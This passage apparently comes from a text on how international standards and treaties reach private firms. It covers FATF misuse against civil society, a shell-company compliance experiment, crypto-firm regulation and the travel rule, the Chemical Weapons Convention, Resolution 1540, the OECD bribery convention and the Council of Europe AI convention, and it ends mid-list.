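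A government can also use anti-money-laundering rules for its own ends. A Hungarian bill of May 2025 would have made banks watch for foreign donations to civil-society organisations. It would also have classed the leaders of these organisations as politically exposed persons, so their bank accounts would have needed the extra checks meant for ministers and heads of state companies under Recommendation 12. The Hungarian bankers' association called the bill impossible to comply with. It was worried mainly about cost and reputation, which is why Reimer sees banks as useful allies.

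Other abuses involve requests for financial information between countries. The Belarusian activist Ales Bialiatski, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, kept money for his human-rights group in personal accounts in Poland and Lithuania after Belarus had withdrawn the group's legal recognition. Both countries gave Belarus his account details when it asked, and in 2011 Belarusian prosecutors used them to bring tax charges against him. Poland and Lithuania later apologised. Their officials had followed the ordinary procedure. Countries usually assume that a request is honest because checking each one would take too long.

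A national terrorist list can have effects abroad even if the country that issued it makes no request to other governments. Commercial databases copy the lists of many countries, including Russia and Türkiye, and banks search these databases when they check customers. Two lawyers surveyed 34 Turks living abroad whose assets Türkiye had frozen in 2021. Respondents reported closed accounts and refused applications, and some believed that the databases had alerted their banks. The survey shows how a bank can carry out a foreign government's decision that has no legal force where the bank is. It cannot show how common such closures are, because it covered only targets of the freezing orders.

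Reimer drew on a survey of civil-society partners and interviews with 17 experts, and mostly looked for cases of abuse. This method is good for learning how abuse works but poor for measuring how much of it there is. The FATF's influence in each case is also hard to determine, because a government that wants to weaken its critics can usually find another reason, and several of these bills copied Russian or American foreign-agent laws that have nothing to do with money laundering.

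The FATF has responded mainly by rewriting Recommendation 8, which covers non-profit organisations. The version it adopted after the attacks of 2001 described them as particularly vulnerable to terrorists, and many governments concluded that they should regulate the whole sector. The FATF dropped that description in 2016. Under its October 2023 revision, countries should identify the organisations actually at risk of financing terrorism, apply "focused, proportionate and risk-based" measures to them, and avoid unduly disrupting legitimate work. They should not impose banks' duties on charities. The FATF made a similar correction in June 2026 with its humanitarian amendment to the Recommendation on terrorist sanctions.

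Under this revision, a government can now receive a lower rating for doing too much. Campaigners can argue to the evaluators that a repressive bill breaches the standard the government claims to follow. The FATF also has a procedure for examining unintended consequences in grey-listed countries, but to start it, campaigners need the support of a member of the FATF or a regional body, or of the World Bank or the IMF.

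The remedy is slow, though. A country's next evaluation may be years away, and a lower rating does not repeal a law. Constitutional courts in Slovakia and Bosnia stopped the laws faster, relying on domestic constitutional rights and, in Bosnia, also on European human-rights conventions. Zimbabwe's government had claimed that it needed a restrictive law on charities to comply with the FATF. Appeals to the World Bank helped delay the bill until it expired, but the government reintroduced it, and the president signed it in April 2025. Where courts are weak and ministers are determined, the main effect of the revised Recommendation is that governments can no longer use the FATF as an excuse for such laws.

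### Whether firms obey: an experiment with shell companies

A firm can also ignore a good law. To find out how often this happens, the political scientists Jason Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson posed as customers of corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients. A launderer who can buy a shell company without showing a passport can then open a bank account in the company's name. Under Recommendation 22, countries should require these providers to identify their clients and the people behind them.

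*Global Shell Games* (2014) reports an experiment in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries. In each email, an invented consultant asked for help setting up a company, said he wanted confidentiality, and asked which documents he would have to supply. The researchers varied the details at random, so any consistent difference between the replies to two versions had to come from the wording.

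The ordinary customer came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. A riskier customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, which should have made a provider suspect bribery. Another came from a country that people associate with terrorism, such as Yemen or Pakistan, and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned the international rules or legal penalties, or offered extra money to avoid the paperwork.

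Of the providers who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification (certified copies of identity documents), and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. Providers were less likely to reply to a customer who appeared to pose a terrorist risk, and less likely to offer that customer an anonymous company. They were also less likely to reply to a customer who appeared to pose a corruption risk, but those who did reply were less likely to demand certified documents than they were with the harmless Norwegian customer. Under the FATF's approach, they should have asked the riskier customer for more.

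Telling providers about the rules, even with a mention of penalties, did not make them comply more often. When the customer offered to pay extra, providers asked for certified documents much less often.

Providers in tax havens complied most often, and those in developing countries complied more often than those in rich ones. Providers in the United States were among the least careful, especially in states that earn money by registering companies.

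The history of the FATF's pressure explains much of this. Small offshore centres had faced blacklists since 2000 and depended on foreign banks, so many had licensed and inspected their providers. The United States had faced criticism but no serious threat. No federal law required American company-formation agents to identify a company's owner, and the states required very little. A Delaware agent who sold a company without identifying its owner was ignoring the FATF's standard but not breaking American law. Because no statute had turned the standard into a duty, this behaviour was to be expected.

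In Britain, by contrast, providers had been legally required to identify clients since 2007, so those who failed to ask were probably counting on weak supervision. Customers could also register a company directly with the state for a few pounds, without proving who they were. Britain did not require new company directors and owners to verify their identity until November 2025.

Price may also matter, because checking passports takes a larger share of profit from a provider that sells thousands of cheap companies online than from an island law firm that charges each client several thousand dollars.

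The experiment has some limits. Providers who did not reply may have been refusing a suspicious customer or ignoring an unpromising email. Some who did not mention documents at first might have demanded them before completing the sale, and the researchers did not buy the companies to find out. Almost half of the providers were in the United States, where no law bound them, so the overall averages depend heavily on that country. The emails also date from 2011 and 2012. Most importantly, banks have more to lose than company agents and are inspected far more often, so they would not necessarily have behaved as badly.

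Because the versions of the email were randomly assigned, comparisons between them are more reliable than the averages. A reminder of the international rule had no detectable benefit, while an offer of money had a large effect in the wrong direction. A provider can't learn from an email about FATF standards whether its own supervisor will ever review the file.

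## How the standard was extended to crypto firms

When the FATF wrote its first rules for banks, its members already licensed and supervised them. In October 2018 it extended the standard to crypto, an industry less than ten years old that few countries licensed and whose firms could serve customers worldwide from a single website. By mid-2026 most of the countries that answered the FATF's survey had passed the main new rule for crypto firms, but far fewer had enforced it.

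### Five years from concern to rule

The FATF calls cryptocurrencies and similar digital tokens virtual assets. They have been a priority for it since 2013, according to a speech from FATF (2020). Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, says the risk was detected in 2014, as quoted by Asianet Newsable. For several years the FATF published only reports and guidance on the subject. In October 2018, its plenary amended Recommendation 15, which had covered new technologies in general, to say that countries should regulate crypto firms, license or register them, and check that they comply.

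The plenary also defined which firms it meant. A virtual asset service provider is a person or company that, as a business and on behalf of someone else, does at least one of these things:

- exchanges virtual assets for ordinary money;
- exchanges one virtual asset for another;
- transfers virtual assets;
- keeps them safe or controls access to them;
- provides financial services connected with the sale of a new virtual asset.

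Like the definition of a financial institution, the definition of a virtual asset service provider depends on what a firm does, whatever it calls itself. It leaves out people who trade with their own money and programmers who write wallet software but never control anyone's coins.

In June 2019, the FATF adopted an interpretive note detailing how its standard applies to crypto firms. They got almost the same duties as banks, including customer due diligence, record-keeping and reporting suspicious transactions. For a one-off transaction, due diligence starts at 1,000 dollars or euros instead of the 15,000 that applies to banks. The supervisor has to be a public authority, so a country cannot leave supervision to an industry association, as it can with lawyers. Countries may prohibit crypto firms instead of regulating them.

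The note also requires each country to license or register, at a minimum, companies created under its laws and individuals whose place of business is there. A country can choose to require a licence from foreign firms that serve its residents as well.

### One transfer between two exchanges

The hardest duty for the industry was the "travel rule", named after an American banking rule of the 1990s. Recommendation 16 already required banks to send the payer's and recipient's details with a wire transfer. The 2019 note applied this requirement to virtual assets, so crypto firms must obtain the details, keep them and pass them on "immediately and securely".

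Suppose Anna, a customer of an exchange in London, sends bitcoin worth 5,000 euros to Kenji, who has an account with an exchange in Tokyo. The blockchain, the public ledger on which bitcoin runs, records the amount and the addresses of the wallets, but no names. The exchanges therefore have to send the names through a separate channel. The FATF's guidance of 2021 divides the work as follows:

| Information | London exchange | Tokyo exchange |
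|---|---|---|
| Anna's name | Collects, verifies and sends it | Receives and keeps it |
| Anna's account number or wallet address | Records and sends it | Receives and keeps it |
| Anna's home address, national identity number, customer number, or date and place of birth | Sends one of these | Receives and keeps it |
| Kenji's name | Asks Anna for it and sends it | Compares it with its own verified records |
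| Kenji's account number or wallet address | Asks Anna for it and sends it | Compares it with its own records |

The London exchange first has to work out who controls the address that Anna typed in, because no public directory links addresses to firms. It must also check that the Tokyo exchange is a legitimate business that will protect Anna's data. It then sends the details before the coins or at the same time. Both exchanges check the names against sanctions lists. If Kenji's name does not match the Tokyo exchange's records, the coins will still arrive, because nobody can refuse a bitcoin transfer, but the exchange can decline to credit them to his account until it has an explanation.

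Below 1,000 dollars or euros, a country may let the exchanges pass on only names and wallet addresses, and they need not verify these unless they suspect something. (The FATF has since revised Recommendation 16, and in June 2026 the plenary approved a consultation on guidance for the new version, so the list of details may change.)

In 2019, banks could already include names in their payment messages, while crypto firms had no system for doing this. They agreed on a common data format in 2020, but then built several competing networks to send the data.

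The rule also binds only regulated firms. If Kenji keeps his coins in software on his own phone, known as an unhosted wallet, the London exchange still asks Anna who he is but has no firm to send her details to. If Anna uses such a wallet too, no firm takes part and the rule does not apply. In the FATF's 2026 survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated these direct transfers considered them high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected figures on them.

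### How many countries have the law and how many enforce it

The FATF has published an update on crypto every year since 2020. In 2022, three years after the note, it counted 29 jurisdictions with a travel rule law and only 11 that had begun to enforce it. The seventh update, by FATF (2026), gives these later figures:

| Year | Had assessed the risk | Had licensed or registered a firm | Had passed the travel rule | Had taken action against crypto firms |
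|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 99 of 151 | – | 35 of 90 | – |
| 2024 | 105 of 147 | 69 of 94 | 65 of 94 | – |
| 2025 | 124 of 163 | 76 of 117 | 85 of 117 | 70 of 96 |
| 2026 | 124 of 145 | 76 of 130 | 91 of 109 | 67 of 95 |

The update gives licensing figures from 2024 onward and compares enforcement only with 2025. The last column covers enforcement action under any rule for crypto firms, but only in countries that require a licence or registration. The totals vary within a year because countries answer only the survey questions that apply to them. For example, a country that is still deciding whether to allow crypto firms does not answer questions about its travel rule.

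In 2026, 147 of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF and its regional bodies answered the survey, including 38 FATF members. The FATF did not check their self-reported answers, and it assumed that the 58 jurisdictions that did not reply had made no progress.

FATF (2026) reported in a press release that the share of jurisdictions with a travel rule law had risen from 73 to 83 per cent in a year. The number with such a law rose only from 85 to 91, and about half of the increase in the share occurred because the calculation included 109 jurisdictions instead of 117. Similarly, the share that had assessed the risk rose from 76 to 86 per cent although the number stayed at 124. About 44 per cent of all 205 jurisdictions have passed a travel rule law, and another 21 do not need one because they prohibit crypto firms entirely.

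Even so, 91 laws in seven years is fast for a rule that no treaty required. Strong laws against terrorist financing spread at a similar pace after 2009.

Enforcement is much further behind. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a travel rule law, 55 had not yet issued a finding or directive or taken any other action against a firm under it. (The update's summary calls this "almost half", but it is 60 per cent.) The FATF suggests that this is because many of the laws are new and some supervisors are still helping firms to correct their mistakes or have cases in progress. Both explanations are plausible, as a supervisor might reasonably spend the first year explaining a rule before punishing anyone for breaking it.

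Mutual evaluations provide a stricter test than the survey. By April 2026 assessors had rated 149 jurisdictions on the revised Recommendation 15:

| Rating | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | 1 |
| Largely compliant | 12 | 51 |
| Partially compliant | 33 | 64 |
| Non-compliant | 8 | 33 |

The share of jurisdictions with one of the top two ratings rose from about a quarter to about a third. Only 13 of the 149 fully met the criterion that covers the travel rule and firms' other duties, and 30 mostly met it. Some of these ratings date from 2020 and don't reflect laws passed since, but the gap between 43 good results and 91 reported laws is large enough to suggest that some of the laws are incomplete.

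The only jurisdiction rated compliant with Recommendation 15 is The Bahamas, which earned the rating in 2022. In November of that year FTX, a very large exchange headquartered there, collapsed after its managers misused billions of dollars of customers' money. The rating may still have been correct, because Recommendation 15 concerns money laundering and does not protect customers from the exchange itself. But the case shows that a good rating on paper may reveal little about the firms in a country.

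The largest markets have done more than the rest to apply the standard. The update's table covers the FATF's 38 member countries and territories and 31 others with substantial crypto activity, which together make up about 97 per cent of the world crypto market. Fifty-five of these 69 report a travel rule law, and 53 report some action against crypto firms. Small markets still matter because a firm can register in one country and serve customers in others.

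### Firms that move offshore

In a 2021 review quoted by the crypto news site Forkast, the FATF warned that a country that took no action could become a "safe haven" for unregulated firms. A foreign exchange may need only a website and an app to reach British customers, whereas a foreign bank usually needs a British licence and access to the payment system.

The 2019 note's minimum does little about this, since it makes licensing the job of the country where the company was created. If that country does not supervise the company, the countries where its customers live can act only if their own laws cover foreign firms. The FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (March 2026) found that 46 per cent of jurisdictions regulate firms based on their activity in the local market, wherever they were created.

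Offshore firms have found several ways around such laws. Some tell customers to hide their location with a virtual private network or to give false information. Others open an account at a licensed exchange while posing as a retail customer, then run their own customers' transactions through it. The exchange sees only one customer and doesn't know who the others are. Offshore firms also avoid the cost of compliance and can charge less, which puts licensed competitors at a disadvantage for obeying the law.

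A country can still reach offshore firms through businesses within its borders. Authorities have asked app stores to remove the firms' apps, restricted their access to local banks and had their websites taken down. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has had more than 1,000 scam websites removed. Some countries also require foreign firms to have a locally based senior compliance officer with full access to customer data, which gives the supervisor someone to question.

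Supervisors also need help from one another. Nigeria's securities regulator used the channels between financial intelligence units to learn who owned several offshore firms under criminal investigation. In another Nigerian case, analysts traced money from an investment fraud to offshore exchanges and found a wallet linked to a global firm that held about $600 million.

The seventh update gives an example of how poor supervision in one country can harm others. A financial group in Cambodia laundered at least 4 billion dollars between August 2021 and January 2025. Much of its business came from scam centres, which trick people abroad into fake investments, and at least 37 million dollars came from North Korean cyberattacks. The issuer of a stablecoin (a token whose price follows a currency such as the dollar) froze 29 million dollars in a wallet linked to the group. The group then launched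 its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

Evaluators rated Cambodia non-compliant on Recommendation 15 in 2021, and in 2026 it still had no travel rule. But the FATF took the country off the grey list in February 2023, while the Huione group was laundering money. In October 2025 the US Treasury barred Huione from the American financial system under American law.

### Bans and services without an operator

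A ban looks like a simple way to meet the standard, and more governments have chosen one. In 2023, 16 of the jurisdictions surveyed prohibited crypto firms at least in part. The number was 33 in both 2025 and 2026, but between those years full bans rose from 17 to 21 and partial bans fell. A partial ban often stops people from paying with crypto but lets them invest in it. China, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have full bans, while Indonesia, Thailand and Türkiye have partial ones.

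A government that bans crypto firms still has to find the ones that operate illegally, without the customer records and inspections that licensing would give it. The update's summary reports no progress in action against illegal firms, but its own figures show that 16 of 21 countries with full bans had taken such action, up from 9 of 17 a year earlier. Evaluators rated six of the 33 countries with bans largely compliant and 16 lower, and the other 11 had no applicable rating. These results are slightly worse than those of other countries.

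Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is harder to regulate because there may be no firm to license or ban. A DeFi service is a program on a blockchain that carries out trades or loans automatically. Its author may no longer control it, and it may have no office or legal owner. The FATF distinguishes services with a known controller, services whose controller is hard to identify, and services that nobody controls. The standard covers the first two kinds.

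Very few countries have applied the standard to decentralised finance (DeFi) services. Of 142 that answered, 132 had not identified a single DeFi service in their territory that met the FATF's definition of a crypto firm. Four required such services to obtain a licence or register, two had licensed or registered one, and one had taken enforcement action. Supervisors often lack the technical staff to work out who can change a program or influence how it runs. In July 2026 the FATF published a separate report on DeFi. It found that fraudsters, ransomware operators and professional launderers were increasingly exploiting these services, according to the Times of Oman's *FATF flags rising misuse of decentralised finance by criminals* (2026). Better guidance may help supervisors find hidden controllers, but if a program truly runs by itself, there is no one for them to hold responsible.

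### Early and late starters

The travel rule works only if the exchanges at both ends of a transfer are willing to take part, but countries have adopted it years apart. People in the industry call this the "sunrise issue", because the sun also rises at different times in different places. Singapore applied the rule from January 2020, Britain from September 2023 and the EU from the end of December 2024. In mid-2026 Kenya and Thailand were still preparing their laws, Argentina had not passed one, and Vietnam had not decided whether to regulate or ban crypto firms.

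If Kenji's exchange were in a country without the rule, it might have no system for receiving Anna's details and no legal reason to build one. The British regulator says the London exchange must take reasonable steps to find out whether the other exchange can receive the details. If it can't, the London exchange must still collect, verify and keep them before it sends the coins. British police can then trace the payment from the London end, but the foreign exchange learns nothing about Anna. The London exchange has paid for a system it can only half use for this payment, an expense that exchanges in the country without the rule have avoided.

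Countries that apply the standard early can put some pressure on those that haven't. Under the FATF's guidance, a country may treat every crypto firm from a jurisdiction without effective licensing as high risk. The country's own exchanges must then make extra checks on those firms, or may stop dealing with them, much as banks do with customers from a blacklisted country.

The FATF's usual pressure on governments is weak on crypto. Under the previous round's rules, a bad rating on Recommendation 15 did little by itself to bring a country closer to grey-listing. Belgium, one of the original sixteen members, was rated non-compliant with the recommendation as recently as 2025.

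### The reviews of large crypto markets

In April 2026 the FATF's ministers made fraud their main concern. According to the FATF's summary of their declaration, they committed to study the role of virtual assets, scam centres and artificial intelligence in fraud. They also promised "full, swift and effective implementation" of the standard in their own countries.

In October, the plenary decided to carry out targeted reviews of jurisdictions with significant crypto activity, according to *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 品傳媒. The FATF will publish the first results in June 2027 and more in October 2027. It plans to choose the jurisdictions by objective criteria, follow up on gaps faster than usual, and offer training to countries that need it. It has not published the criteria or the names of the jurisdictions. ComplyAdvantage, which sells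 compliance software, sees the reviews as a response to the April declaration, 品傳媒 reports.

The FATF already measures crypto activity for its table of large markets, to identify countries with more than 0.25 per cent of world trading or a place among the top 30 for crypto ownership and use. If it uses similar measures to choose countries for the reviews, it could include rich members that have little to fear from the grey list. The reviews would also let the FATF act without waiting for each country's next full evaluation. Their first results are due eight years after the FATF completed the rules for crypto firms.

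## How a treaty reaches private firms

The FATF took eight months to turn its decision on crypto firms into detailed rules, and no parliament had to ratify them. Governments that want a firmer commitment from one another can write a treaty. Like a FATF Recommendation, a treaty usually creates no new duty for a company until national law imposes one.

### From signature to legal force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, defines a treaty by criteria other than its title, so an agreement called a "convention" or "protocol" is normally a treaty too. Turner points out in *The Financial Action Task Force* (2015) that this definition does not exclude finance, yet governments have written few treaties on financial regulation.

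Governments usually commit themselves to a treaty in two steps. A minister or ambassador signs the text, which signals approval and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally accepting it as binding, often after a vote in parliament. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must support ratification. Turner notes that since the Second World War presidents have also been able to make agreements that Congress approves without that majority.

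A treaty with many parties usually takes effect only when enough states have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, could take effect only 180 days after the 65th ratification. Negotiators worked on the text for more than a decade before it opened for signature on 13 January 1993. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, and the convention took effect on 29 April 1997, more than four years after the first signatures.

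A state can sometimes join a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or changes part of the treaty for that state. The UN convention against organised crime, for example, lets a state refuse the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its articles. The US Congress nevertheless included a similar exception in its implementing act, which lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

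States can also leave a treaty. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, though none has done so. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, each six months after giving notice. Withdrawal ends a state's obligations to the other parties but does not by itself repeal the national statute, so firms must keep obeying the statute until the legislature changes it.

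### When courts apply a treaty directly

Some treaties bind firms without a statute. A passenger injured on an international flight can sue the airline under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which sets out when an airline must pay and how much. American courts apply the convention directly, and lawyers call such a treaty self-executing.

Whether a court may apply a treaty directly depends partly on the country's constitution. Dutch courts apply treaty provisions that are clear enough to bind individuals, even when a Dutch statute conflicts with them. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an act. The United States Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but American courts enforce only those meant to work without further legislation. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that Texas courts did not have to follow a judgment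 of the International Court of Justice, although the United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with that court's decisions.

Whether a treaty can bind a firm directly also depends on its wording. The Montreal Convention states what an airline owes its passengers, whereas Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention states what "each State Party" must do and leaves the penalties to national law. Because the article sets no penalties itself, even a Dutch judge could hardly sentence a company under it.

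### A chemical plant and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with private firms because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in a single step. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with little peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry makes in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

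A state that ratifies the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass laws to carry it out. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws, explains that Article VI requires states to ensure that people within their jurisdiction produce, trade and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. Under Article VII, a state must also prohibit people and companies from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, with criminal penalties that apply to its nationals wherever they are. At the parties' annual conference, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) reminded governments in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that each must do this through its own constitutional processes.

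In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 passes these duties on. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the act places legal requirements on all companies and universities, among others. Each party to the convention must set up a national authority to deal with it, and Britain's is housed in the department.

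Suppose a British company makes 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. The declaration threshold for this chemical is one tonne, so the company must report its production to the National Authority. The authority includes the figures in Britain's annual declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention. Because the plant makes more than ten tonnes, the OPCW may also inspect it. The OPCW gives the British government at least 48 hours' notice, and its inspectors check that the plant's activity matches the declaration and that nobody there is making a Schedule 1 chemical. The company has to let them in because the British act makes it an offence to obstruct them.

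The FATF has no close equivalent to OPCW inspections. Its evaluators interview a sample of banks during a visit, but they have no right to enter a branch and examine its files. An OPCW inspector has access because the state promised it in a treaty and then put that promise into its law. Money can still limit how often inspectors visit. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported "restoring 241 industry inspections", the number the OPCW carried out each year before the pandemic.

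Governments can get the order of these steps wrong. Britain passed its act in April 1996, before ratifying in May. The United States ratified first, on 25 April 1997, four days before the convention took effect. Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue its main regulations for industry until the end of 1999. For more than two and a half years, the convention bound the United States, but most American chemical companies had no legal duty to submit the declarations it required.

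Courts decide what an implementing statute covers. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged her under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour because it read the act as not covering an ordinary local crime like hers.

### How many states have passed the laws

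Under the convention, every party needs a minimum set of laws, even if it has no chemical industry. The OPCW calls these the initial measures. They include definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, the extension of those penalties to nationals abroad, and a legal basis for more detailed regulations. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 193 parties as of 31 July 2025:

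| Legislation reported to the OPCW | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all the initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Covers some of them | 35 | 36 |
| None reported | 47 | 27 |
| Gives inspectors full access to plants | 95 | 118 |

Only 67 per cent of the parties therefore had full basic legislation 28 years after the convention took effect. The number of parties with such legislation has grown by about two a year since 2013, and at that pace the other 63 would take more than three decades to adopt it. The figure for inspectors' access is harder to judge, because some states with no plants to declare have passed a law on access, while others that have plants have not reported one.

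Governments also report these figures themselves. The OPCW sends a questionnaire, asks about inconsistencies and reads some of the laws, but unlike the FATF, it does not send a team of foreign experts to rate each country's legislation. Of the 27 states that had reported no legislation, only nine answered the 2025 questionnaire. Some governments told the OPCW that they lacked a full overview of their own laws on the subject.

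Twenty-five of the 27 have a draft, but some drafts have been stuck for years. A country with no chemical industry and few legal drafters has little reason to prioritize the bill. The OPCW's approach is gentler than a grey list and apparently slower. It offers to review drafts, pairs experienced authorities with new ones and invites politicians to visit. In the year to July 2025, it brought four decision makers from one country to learn why the legislation matters and how to argue for it.

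The convention puts economic pressure on countries that stay outside it. Since April 2000, it has barred parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. During the American debate on ratification, the chemical industry supported the treaty and warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. But this pressure ends when a state ratifies, because a party can trade with other parties even if it never passes the required laws.

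The convention's articles are hard to amend, because a single vote against a change at the amendment conference blocks it, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it. The lists of chemicals, called schedules, are easier to change, because the parties agreed in advance that technical amendments could take effect without new ratifications. They first changed the schedules in November 2019, after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The additions to Schedule 1 covered Novichok agents, the family used in that attack, and bound all parties from 7 June 2020.

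The changes reached national law much more slowly. By July 2025, they had taken effect in only 82 parties, either through an amendment or automatically. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW that they had. The new rules applied in 21 of the 29 parties in the Western group and in 13 of the 52 in Africa. Drafting style explains part of the difference. A statute that copies the convention's list has to be amended when the list changes, while one that refers to the list can update automatically, as British money-laundering rules do when the FATF changes its black list.

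If a party breaks the convention, the others can suspend its rights or bring the case to the UN Security Council. Syria joined in 2013 and then used chemical weapons again. The OPCW (2026) describes more than 11 years of trying to clear up a Syrian declaration that was "neither accurate nor complete". In 2021 the parties took away Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, a penalty similar to the FATF's later suspension of Russia. The other states had clear legal grounds for complaint under the treaty, but the main change came in December 2024, when the Syrian government fell and its successors began to co-operate.

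### A duty to legislate without ratification

The Security Council can require every UN member to pass laws without asking any of them to ratify a new treaty. It did so for terrorist financing in 2001 and for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. All members must comply because they accepted the Council's authority when they joined. Resolution 1540 therefore also binds the few states that are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, such as North Korea, Egypt and Israel. Israel signed the convention in 1993 but has not ratified it.

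Private business was a large part of the proliferation problem that Resolution 1540 addressed. Investigators had just exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A Malaysian engineering company had made centrifuge parts that were on their way to Libya, and the Malaysian police concluded that it had broken no law. The resolution requires states to prohibit private persons and companies from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also protect sensitive materials and control exports. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law in 2010, six years after the resolution.

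The Council's committee for the resolution reported in 2011 that 140 states had laws prohibiting the spread of these weapons, up from 65 in 2006. By 2022 about 185 of the 193 UN members had sent the committee at least one report on what they had done, although the resolution had called for the first reports within six months. A report may show that a country has done very little, so the number of countries reporting is weaker evidence of legal change than the number with laws. Those 140 states' laws do not necessarily cover everything in the resolution, and many of them probably exist because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW staff explain at regional workshops which duties in the resolution and the convention overlap.

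The rise from 65 to 140 is still quick for laws of this kind. How much the resolution's binding force contributed is unclear, because the committee also became better at collecting information. The committee keeps a public record of each country's laws and matches governments with offers of help, but it doesn't publish a list of failing states. The Council's earlier order on terrorist financing was just as binding, yet most of the strong laws came only after the FATF began its current lists. A legal duty on the state seems to work better when somebody checks compliance and failure has consequences.

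Some governments also objected that 15 Security Council members, five of them with a veto, had written a rule for every country, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Countries outside the FATF make a similar complaint about its forty members.

### A treaty that relies on peer review

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention combines a binding treaty with evaluations like the FATF's. Its parties must make it a crime to bribe a foreign public official and must be able to punish companies as well as individuals. States signed the convention on 17 December 1997, and it entered into force only 14 months later, on 15 February 1999. It now has more than forty parties, about as many as the FATF has members.

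The parties review one another through the OECD's Working Group on Bribery. Experts from two countries lead each evaluation. The first evaluations examine a country's laws, and later ones examine how prosecutors use them. The group publishes the reports. The country under review can comment but cannot block the group's conclusions.

Britain, one of the more awkward cases, ratified the convention in 1998 but for years relied mainly on bribery statutes from 1889 to 1916, under which prosecutors found it very hard to convict a large company. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office ended its investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, after the Saudis threatened to stop co-operating on counter-terrorism. Campaigners challenged this in court, citing an article of the convention that forbids prosecutors to consider relations with another state. In 2008 the House of Lords, then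 Britain's highest court, upheld the decision to end the investigation without ruling on whether it breached the convention.

The Working Group sharply criticised Britain that October. It warned that business partners and development banks might have to examine British companies more closely if the law stayed as it was. This threat works much like a grey listing. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. A company now commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. The Working Group's pressure probably helped, but Britain's own Law Commission had been recommending reform since 1998. The Act came eleven years after the convention entered into force, so a reluctant government can delay for a long time even when it has ratified a treaty and faces regular reviews.

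### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on artificial intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join it. The convention requires its parties to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Its rules apply fully to public authorities and to private firms that act on their behalf. For all other private firms, Article 3 gives each party a choice. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, or it can take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. Three parties or signatories had announced their choice by October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database:

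- Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private firms.
- The European Union will do the same through its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that already places duties on firms.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not specify.

A Norwegian and a Ukrainian company could therefore face quite different rules under the same treaty. The choice made it easier for governments with few AI laws to sign, but it also makes it hard to tell from a state's signature what its companies will have to do. Ratification changes little for firms in the EU, because the AI Act applies to them anyway.

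The convention was not yet in force in late 2026. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified, so the convention could not take effect before 1 February 2027. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, before the EU ratified, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

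### Recommendations that call for treaties

Governments do not have to choose between a standard and a treaty. Under Recommendation 36, countries should join and fully implement four UN conventions:

- the 1988 convention against drug trafficking;
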